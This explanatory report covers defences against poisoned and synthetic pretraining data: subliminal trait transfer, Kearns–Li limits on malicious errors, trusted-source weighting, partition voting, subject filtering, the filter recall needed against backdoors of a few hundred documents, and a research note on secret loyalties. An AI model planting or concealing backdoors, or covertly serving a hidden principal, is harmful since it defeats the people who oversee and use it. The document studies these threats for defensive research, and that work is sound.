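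### The generator's errors and habits

Builders who add synthetic text have to decide how far to trust the generator, as they would any other source.

A generator can introduce an error even when it copies the words of the original. In an example from the appendix to Kang and colleagues' study, a car part is described on a product page as having 100 percent more cooling area than the standard one. In the question-and-answer version, the question is about the cooling area of the standard part, and the answer is "100% more cooling area than the stock unit". A reader would spot the mistake at once, but a quality classifier might well miss it because the text is fluent and on topic.

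SmolLM2, which generated FinePhrase, makes many errors. Niklaus and colleagues checked 10,000 of its word problems and found that only 57.3 percent of the equations were correct and 23 percent of the outputs contained no digits. A similarly sized Qwen model got 78.9 percent of its equations right. Yet models trained on SmolLM2's text scored higher on average than models trained on Qwen's, 16.55 compared with 14.49.

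The researchers blame Qwen's uniform style, which they call template collapse. Of the 10,000 word problems Qwen generated, 7,619 began with the same ten characters, and only 40 different openings appeared, compared with 1,897 for SmolLM2. This explanation is plausible but doesn't fit the other generators well. Gemma had 1,857 different openings and scored only 14.72, while Falcon had 476 and came second with 15.54. SmolLM2's post-training included rewriting tasks, which may matter more.

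Errors in synthetic text may still do harm that the benchmarks miss, because the benchmarks contain few questions that would reveal a false fact learned from one particular rewritten page. The REWIRE paper tested factual accuracy and found that it improved, but the generator was about 40 times larger than SmolLM2.

Errors from a single generator are also more worrying than the same number of errors spread across the web. People who write web pages make different mistakes, and many of their readers correct them. If a generator consistently misreads a certain kind of sentence, the same mistake can appear throughout its output. FinePhrase, for example, contains 1.35 billion samples from one model. Graf and colleagues found that a generator also passes on most false claims in the pages it rewrites.

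Rewriting can hide benchmark leakage too. The Hugging Face team searched for ten-word overlaps with test questions and flagged 735 documents per billion tokens in its rephrased text, compared with 841 in the original pages. The lower count may only mean that the generator reworded leaked questions.

### Subliminal learning

A generator can also pass on a trait that its text never mentions. In the experiments by Clarke and colleagues, for example, a model learned from lists of numbers to answer in German. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, have it continue lists of random numbers, and discard any output that contains anything but numbers. They then train a student, another copy of the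 same model, on the lists. Afterwards, the student names cats as its favourite animal more often.

The original explanation depends on the two models starting from the same parameters. Suppose the teacher's parameters differ from the shared starting point by a small change Δ. On any input, this changes the teacher's output by about *J*Δ, where the matrix *J* describes how each output responds to each parameter. If the student trains to match that output with a squared-error loss, its first step is approximately η*J*<sup>T</sup>*J*Δ, where η is the step size. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

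$$\Delta^{\mathsf{T}}\big(\eta J^{\mathsf{T}} J \Delta\big) = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

So the student never moves away from the teacher's change and usually moves somewhat towards it, even if the inputs are only numbers. If the models start from different parameters, *J* differs between them and the guarantee no longer holds. The argument doesn't show that the student will pick up a given trait, since it may move towards other parts of the teacher's change.

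Nief and colleagues argue that the effect is fragile. The usual experiments use LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by freezing the original parameters and training a small addition to them. In their tests, the effect was strongest when this addition was of medium size, and it vanished when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction before a conversation. One student named wolves in 50.4 percent of its answers with the system prompt used in training and in 12.9 percent with no system prompt, compared with 8.9 percent before training.

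Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found otherwise in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. When they trained all the parameters of a small model, Pythia-160M, the students still acquired the teacher's preference. They also found the effect when the teacher and student were different models, though it was usually much weaker. The table shows how often a student's preference exceeded that of every control student, and how much it typically rose in those cases.

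| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting parameters, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting parameters, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting parameters and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo, which have different designs | 14% | 2.5 |

A shared starting point therefore matters a lot but isn't necessary. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came only after the student had trained for so long that its general language ability was damaged.

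Much of the hidden signal can lie in how often the teacher uses each number. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with randomly drawn numbers that matched only those frequencies, and between 40 and 92 percent of the effect remained in Pythia models. In OLMo models, only 5 to 36 percent remained, so the order of the numbers, or their relation to the prompt, must carry more of the signal there.

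### Whether this happens in pretraining

None of these experiments shows subliminal learning in pretraining. Despite their paper's title, Tang and colleagues fine-tuned models saved at different points in pretraining, rather than pretraining any model on a teacher's text.

Their results still give some idea of when a model becomes susceptible. With number lists, the effect was weak in the earlier versions they tested and rose sharply later in pretraining. In a separate set-up, the student learned from the teacher's full probabilities for each next token. There, the effect was almost absent in versions saved after 2,000 of the 143,000 training steps but present in those saved after 4,000. The number-list set-up is closer to training on a synthetic corpus, which contains the generator's text but not its probabilities.

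Ordinary pretraining is a less favourable setting for the effect because the student starts from random parameters, the generator is usually a different model, and web text dilutes the generator's output. But a corpus may contain hundreds of billions of tokens from one generator, and prose can carry more than numbers can. Tang and colleagues cite two 2026 studies in which preferences passed between different model families through ordinary text, even after filtering.

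The risk is probably greater in midtraining, because a company may continue training its own pretrained model on text from an assistant built on that same model. Using a generator from an unrelated model family would be a sensible precaution, though not a guarantee. Builders should also keep the original pages and record which generator wrote each document, so they can replace a generator's output if they later find a problem with it.

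Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026), in *Defense via Consensus*, propose checking several sources against one another. They fine-tune a separate teacher on each source, then generate new training text using only what the teachers agree on. In the simplest version, each next token gets the lowest probability that any teacher assigns to it, and the program rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose one teacher gives "panda", "eagle" and "dog" probabilities of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, and another gives them 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. The lowest values are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which become 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 after rescaling. Averaging would have left "panda" and "eagle" at 0.35 each.

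The researchers tested this on an 8-billion-parameter model using two data sources. One carried a hidden preference for pandas and the other for eagles, and both taught the model to end its answers with a joke. The researchers report that their method suppressed the animal preferences and kept the jokes.

This was done in fine-tuning, where training one teacher per source is practical. In pretraining, it would require a full training run for each source. The method also assumes that more sources teach the useful behaviour than teach any one unwanted behaviour. If the same generator wrote the text in every source, all the teachers could pick up that generator's trait, and the agreement rule would keep it.

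## What can be guaranteed when some sources are hostile

Since the 1980s, theorists have studied what a learning algorithm can achieve without being told which of its data is reliable. Most of their guarantees are for classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, and carry over only loosely to language models. But the proofs make it fairly clear which attacks a method can rule out.

### The share of bad examples that no learner can survive

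Kearns and Li (1993), in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, considered an attacker who controls a share β of a learner's examples and can replace them with anything. The attacker knows the right answers, knows how the learner works and has unlimited computing power. They proved that no learner can guarantee an error rate below ε unless

$$\beta < \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}$$

For an error rate below 10 percent, the attacker must control less than 9.1 percent of the examples. Collecting more data doesn't change this.

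The proof constructs two situations that look identical to the learner. Suppose a learner gets a list of edible mushrooms with 1,000 correct entries, 900 white and 100 red. The attacker adds 100 brown ones, which are poisonous, so 9.1 percent of the list is false. The list would look the same if the brown ones were edible, the red ones were poisonous and the attacker had added the red ones. The attacker treats the list of poisonous mushrooms in the same way. Whatever the learner concludes about red and brown, it will be wrong about a tenth of the edible mushrooms or a tenth of the poisonous ones in one of the two situations.

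Random mistakes do much less harm than deliberate ones. For some tasks, a learner can still succeed when almost half the labels are randomly wrong. Kearns and Li showed that a learner can keep its error rate below ε if an attacker controls less than ε/4 of the training examples. To do this, the learner has to fit as many of the examples as possible, which may take an impractical amount of computation.

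This guarantee limits the average error over ordinary inputs, which almost never contain a trigger. The 250 poisoned documents in the experiments by Souly and colleagues made up 0.00016 percent of the largest corpus, so a learner with this guarantee could keep its errors below 0.001 percent of inputs. It could still produce gibberish every time the trigger appears.

### Comparing each source with a trusted set

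A learner can do better if it knows which source each example came from. Konstantinov and Lampert (2019), in *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*, assumed that the builder has a small trusted set of examples and several larger sources of unknown quality. They measure a source's distance from the trusted set as

$$d_i = \sup_h \big|L_i(h) - L_T(h)\big|$$

Here *L<sub>i</sub>*(*h*) is the average loss of a model *h* on source *i*, and *L<sub>T</sub>*(*h*) is its average loss on the trusted set. The distance is the largest gap that any model under consideration could show, so it is small only if every model does about equally well on both. They then choose the weights *k<sub>i</sub>* that minimise

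$$\sum_i k_i d_i + \lambda\sqrt{\sum_i \frac{k_i^2}{m_i}}$$

where *m<sub>i</sub>* is the number of examples in source *i*, and the weights add up to 1 with none below zero. The sum on the left favours sources that resemble the trusted set. The square root is smallest when the weights are proportional to size, so it favours using all the data. The constant λ sets the balance, and the builder picks it by testing different values on the trusted set.

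Setting the derivatives to zero gives a simple rule. Sources whose distance exceeds a cut-off μ get no weight, and the others get weights proportional to *m<sub>i</sub>*(μ − *d<sub>i</sub>*). The cut-off satisfies

$$\sum_{d_i<\mu} m_i(\mu - d_i)^2 = \lambda^2$$

The table applies this to three invented sources.

| Source | Documents | Distance | λ = 1 | λ = 10 | λ = 100 | λ very large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
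| Licensed archive | 10,000 | 0.02 | 100% | 27% | 11% | 5% |
| News site | 40,000 | 0.04 | 0% | 73% | 40% | 20% |
| Forum | 150,000 | 0.30 | 0% | 0% | 49% | 75% |

When λ is 10, the cut-off is 0.08, because 10,000 × 0.06² + 40,000 × 0.04² = 100. The archive and the news site then get weights in the ratio 600 to 1,600, and the forum gets none. If λ is very small, the builder uses only the source closest to the trusted set, and as λ becomes very large, the weights become proportional to the sources' sizes.

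Konstantinov and Lampert tested the method on simple linear classifiers. In one experiment, the classifier had to tell positive from negative reviews of an Amazon product, using 100 trusted reviews of that product and 100 reviews of each of 956 other products. With the method, it misclassified 28.9 percent of reviews, compared with 30.1 percent when trained on the trusted reviews alone and 31.2 percent when trained on all the reviews merged.

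In another experiment, they split animal photographs into one trusted group and 59 others, then corrupted some of the others, for example by shuffling the labels or blurring the images. With 50 of the 59 corrupted, the method clearly beat merging all the groups in 468 of 510 combinations of task and corruption, and clearly beat using the trusted group alone in 442. It was never clearly worse than either. The trusted group therefore let the method work even when most groups were corrupt, whereas methods that take the median of separately trained models broke down.

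This method would be hard to use directly in pretraining. A large network could memorise one source and do badly on another, so if the distance covers every possible setting of its parameters, almost any two sources will look far apart. The distance also doesn't distinguish hostile text from harmless text of a different kind. Computer code would be far from a trusted set of encyclopaedia articles, so a builder would need a trusted set for each kind of text.

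Rare poison is a more basic problem because it barely changes a source's average loss. Suppose the loss on each document lies between 0 and 1, and an attacker alters 250 documents in a source of a million. No model's average loss on that source can change by more than 0.00025, so the distance can't either. The method can catch a source full of junk or propaganda, but a backdoor in an otherwise good source would barely affect the weights.

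### Relying on an honest majority

*On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* (Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues, 2020) replaces the trusted set with the assumption that more than half of the sources are honest. Its algorithm measures the distance between every pair of sources, keeps each source that is close to at least half of the others, and trains on the sources it keeps. Honest sources are kept because they resemble one another. A hostile source is kept only if it is close to at least one honest source, in which case it does little damage to average performance.

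If *h* sources are honest, each source has *m* examples and a share α of the sources is hostile, the extra error is at most roughly

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{hm}} + \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{m}}$$

leaving out constants and logarithms. With ten sources of 10,000 examples, two of them hostile, this comes to 0.0055. A single honest source of that size would give 0.01, so an honest owner of data can gain by pooling it with others even if some of them are malicious. The attacker may also choose which sources to corrupt after seeing all the data, though the guarantee is then somewhat weaker.

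Konstantinov and colleagues proved that a learner can't be robust, however much data it has, if it merges all the sources and ignores which one each document came from. Each source must also be large. Adding more small sources doesn't drive the error to zero, because a small hostile source can look like an honest but unusual one. If each source has only one document, the hostile share of sources equals the hostile share of documents, so the kind of limit that Kearns and Li found applies again.

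For web text, the assumption least likely to hold is that all honest sources draw from the same distribution. Wikipedia and GitHub are both mostly honest, but their content is very different. A builder would also have to group sites by owner before looking for a majority, because otherwise the roughly 150 sites of the Pravda network would count as 150 sources. An attacker can also post comments on thousands of honest sites without controlling any source.

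### Splitting the data and taking a vote

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) gives a guarantee for single predictions instead of averages. The method divides the training data into separate parts using a hash function, which computes a number from each example's content. It trains one model on each part, and the models vote on the answer for each input. An example's part depends only on the example itself, so adding or removing one example changes one part and at most one vote.

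The number of poisoned examples that a vote withstands follows from this. In the worst case, a single poisoned example moves one vote from the winner to the runner-up, which cuts the winner's lead by two. If the lead is *g* votes, then *r* poisoned examples leave a lead of at least *g* − 2*r*, and the answer is safe as long as

$$r < \frac{g}{2}$$

Suppose 50 models vote, with 35 for "cat" and 10 for "dog". The lead is 25, so the answer withstands 12 poisoned examples, which could switch at most 12 votes to "dog" and leave "cat" ahead by 23 to 22. Even a unanimous vote can't withstand more poisoned examples than half the number of models.

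The table shows results for handwritten digits and for small colour photographs in ten categories. The last column gives the number of examples that could be added or removed while the model still classified at least half of the test images correctly.

| Task | Models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
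| Digits | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| Photographs | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| Photographs | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |

Using more models gives more protection only if each can still learn the task. With 250 models, each saw about 200 photographs and learned so little that their votes scattered and the winning answer's lead shrank. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) conjectures a limit on how much poisoning any defence can withstand. If this holds, no defence can beat this kind of voting by more than a constant factor, provided the models need as few examples as possible to learn the task.

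*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the guarantee also covers backdoors if the trigger has no effect on models trained without poison. But each guarantee applies to one exact input. Even if the vote on a question has a large lead, the same question with a trigger added needs its own vote and guarantee.

### Guarantees for generated text

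A classifier gives one answer, whereas a language model chooses hundreds of tokens, each depending on the ones before. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) extends the vote to generated text by having all the models agree on each token before any of them continues. A passage is then only as safe as its least safe token. Ghitu and Wicker distinguish stability, which means that poison can't change the text at all, from validity, which means that poison can't make the models produce a particular harmful text. Validity is easier to guarantee because the attacker has to gather votes for one specific target.

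In their largest test, they trained a language model with a billion parameters to call software tools. They divided 50,000 examples into 500 parts of 100 and fine-tuned a copy of the model on each part. For the median request, an attacker would have to alter at least 249 examples, or 0.5 percent of the data, to make the system produce a different valid tool call. That is nearly the maximum possible with 500 models. The copies' vote chose the right tool 67 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for the model before this training. An answer took 150 seconds on one graphics processor instead of 0.3, because the copies ran one after another.

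The guarantees were much weaker for longer text. In a second test, Ghitu and Wicker split a dataset of human preferences between chatbot answers into 20 parts. If an attacker altered one example, plain voting guaranteed that about the first six tokens, on average, would stay the same, and a better voting rule raised this to about eight. If the attacker altered nine examples, plain voting guaranteed half a token or less, and the better rule guaranteed about one.

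In practice, the vote protected against more poisoning than the guarantee covers. Ghitu and Wicker tested it with an existing attack that manipulates 10 percent of the preference data. In the worst case, the attack succeeded 48.9 percent of the time against a single model and 5.7 percent of the time against the vote of 20. With that much poison, every part of the data would have contained some, so the guarantee didn't apply. The improvement may have come partly from training each model on only a twentieth of the poisoned examples.

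All of these guarantees cover only post-training. The copies in each test came from the same pretrained model, so a backdoor planted in pretraining would be in every copy, and they could all vote for the attacker's output.

### Why this costs too much in pretraining

To guarantee safety against 250 poisoned documents, a builder would have to split the corpus among more than 500 models. Each would get about 12 billion of Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion tokens, the same amount that Souly and colleagues used for their smallest models. The total training computation needn't rise, since each model would train for a five-hundredth as long, but each would learn far less than Olmo 3. Voting could correct some of their separate mistakes, but it couldn't supply facts that most of them hadn't learned. Training every model on its own 5.9 trillion tokens would take 500 times the computation and nearly 3 quadrillion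 tokens. Either way, every answer would require running all 500 models.

A smaller split might give useful protection without a guarantee. The proof assumes that a single poisoned document can compromise a model, but in Souly's experiments 100 were not enough. If a builder divided a corpus into 20 parts, 250 poisoned documents would leave 12 or 13 in each, and an attacker would need about 5,000 to get 250 into every part. Each model would still lose most of its training data, since it would train on only a twentieth of the corpus, or about 295 billion tokens. Other attacks might also need fewer documents.

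A builder with a large trusted corpus could instead pretrain one model on that corpus and divide only the distrusted sources among copies of it. This would preserve most of the model's knowledge, but running the copies would be slower than running a single model.

### Filtering out a known subject

Filtering takes much less compute because the builder still trains only one model. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether filtering can keep a whole subject out of a model, in this case knowledge related to biological weapons. It measured that knowledge with questions on related but harmless biology.

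The full filter has two stages. A program first searches each document for words from a list of technical terms. If it finds at least two, a small classifier decides whether to remove the document. Only 8.4 percent of pretraining documents reached the classifier, so building and running the filter took just 0.83 percent as much computation as training the model. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed all of those documents.

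O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens with and without filtering. The table shows their scores.

| Filter | Target subject, multiple choice | Target subject, options not shown together | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strict, word list only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Two-stage | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing on the harder form of the test, where the model can't compare the possible answers. Their general scores hardly changed. The models also stayed resistant when the researchers fine-tuned them on 300 million tokens about the missing subject, whereas earlier safeguards added in post-training usually failed within a few hundred steps. The models could still use the information if it was in the prompt, for example from a web search.

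This is good evidence that filtering pretraining text can have a lasting effect. But the researchers knew what they were looking for and had 24,453 scientific papers on the target subject as examples. The collection those papers came from, together with its tests, had cost its makers more than $200,000. The similar results of the two filters also suggest that the researchers could miss some documents and still succeed.

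O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small part of the corpus, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity. Other researchers had found that removing toxic text sometimes made models easier to manipulate. A backdoor is probably more like precise knowledge, since a model is unlikely to learn an arbitrary link between a trigger and a response from other text. Filtering may therefore work against backdoors, but the documents that contain the link are hard to find.

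### How many poisoned documents a filter can miss

A builder looking for unknown poison has no examples of it, and an attacker can make it resemble ordinary text. Hu and colleagues argue that a filter would have to catch nearly all the poisoned documents, but that poison in plain prose gives it little to detect.

If *n* poisoned documents arrive and the filter's recall is *r*, then *n*(1 − *r*) get through. With 2,500 documents, a recall of 90 percent leaves 250, which was enough for the gibberish backdoor in Souly's experiments. A recall of 97 percent leaves 75, fewer than the 100 that failed. The seemingly small improvement could decide whether the attack works. To leave no more than 100, the filter needs the following recall:

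| Poisoned documents that arrive | Recall needed |
|---|---|
| 250 | 60% |
| 2,500 | 96% |
| 25,000 | 99.6% |
| 250,000 | 99.96% |

Two filters can do better than one if they make different mistakes. If each catches 90 percent and their misses are unrelated, only 25 of the 2,500 documents get through. But if both mainly detect clumsy writing, they will miss the same well-written poison, and the second filter will add almost nothing.

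Measuring recall is also difficult. A builder can plant harmless test documents and count how many the filter catches, but a small test isn't precise enough. If the filter catches 97 of 100, its true recall could plausibly be from about 91 to 99 percent, which would leave between roughly 15 and 210 of the 2,500 documents. The test also measures recall only for the kinds of poison the builder thought of.

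False alarms are easier to tolerate. If the filter wrongly removed 1 percent of the 9.8 billion documents left after Olmo's makers removed duplicates, it would discard 98 million good documents along with about 2,400 poisoned ones. Most builders could spare 1 percent of their text. But only about one in 40,000 of the removed documents would be poisoned, so nobody could tell whether an attack had taken place by reading a sample of them.

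### A worked decision about one source

Builders can combine these estimates with a source's measured benefit. All the numbers in the following example are invented, except the rough thresholds used to set the chances of success.

A team is considering a large forum archive. Its proxy models suggest that the archive would raise the average test score by 0.40 points. The team thinks there is a 5 percent chance that somebody has planted 2,500 poisoned documents in it, and would give up 20 points to avoid releasing a model with a backdoor. The expected harm is

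$$0.05 \times (\text{chance that the backdoor works}) \times 20$$

The team can filter the archive, use only part of it or leave it out:

| Option | Benefit | Poisoned documents left, if attacked | Chance the backdoor works, if attacked | Expected harm | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole archive, 90% recall | 0.40 | 250 | 90% | 0.90 | −0.50 |
| Whole archive, 97% recall | 0.38 | 75 | 5% | 0.05 | +0.33 |
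| 40% of the archive, 90% recall | 0.25 | 100 | 10% | 0.10 | +0.15 |
| Leave it out | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 |

The stricter filter removes a little good text but is clearly worth using. If the team can't build it, the team should use only part of the archive.

The case for using the whole archive is more robust with the stricter filter, because it holds even if the chance of an attack is as high as 38 percent. With the weaker filter, the chance must be below 2.2 percent, and nobody can measure it accurately enough to know whether it is. The estimate of harm matters just as much. A team whose model will run commands on customers' computers might put the harm at 1,000 points instead of 20. It should then leave the archive out, because the expected harm is 2.5 points even with the stricter filter.

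The calculation also counts only the poisoned documents in the archive. If the same attacker had left 75 poisoned documents in each of three other sources, adding the archive would bring the total from 225 to 300. A team should therefore estimate the number of poisoned documents in the whole mixture with and without the new source.

### Protecting the record of the data

All these methods rely on the builder knowing what went into the training data, but an employee or an intruder could add text after the filters have run. The research organisation Forethought addresses this threat in *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026). Forethought is mainly concerned with secret loyalties, in which an advanced model covertly works for a person or group and passes that loyalty on to later models.

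The note describes three levels of security. Under Plan A, a company prevents anyone from swapping a deployed model for another, audits the finished model for hidden behaviour, and keeps a tamper-proof record of all the training data. It can then filter the data before training or use the record to guide the audits. Plan B leaves out the record, and Plan C has only the audits. The note's author suspected in January 2026 that leading AI companies were at Plan C.

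Forethought proposes contests to find out which protections are necessary. One team plants a backdoor, and another tries to detect or remove it with a fixed set of methods. If the attackers fail, they get more power, such as the ability to test their poison repeatedly against the filter. If they succeed, the defenders improve their methods or get additional protections. One such protection is keeping the filter's details secret. This would make it harder for attackers to adapt, but it conflicts with the openness that let outside researchers test the filters used for Olmo 3.

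The note suggests giving about 55 percent of additional research effort to Plan B, 40 percent to Plan A and 5 percent to Plan C. The author expects companies to need Plan A eventually, but favors Plan B because its risks are higher and companies may have to rely on it if AI advances quickly. These figures are guesses. Forethought calls the document a "rough research note" and says it is less confident than usual in the methods and conclusions. The note contains no experiments, so it doesn't show how much a tamper-proof record would reduce the risk.
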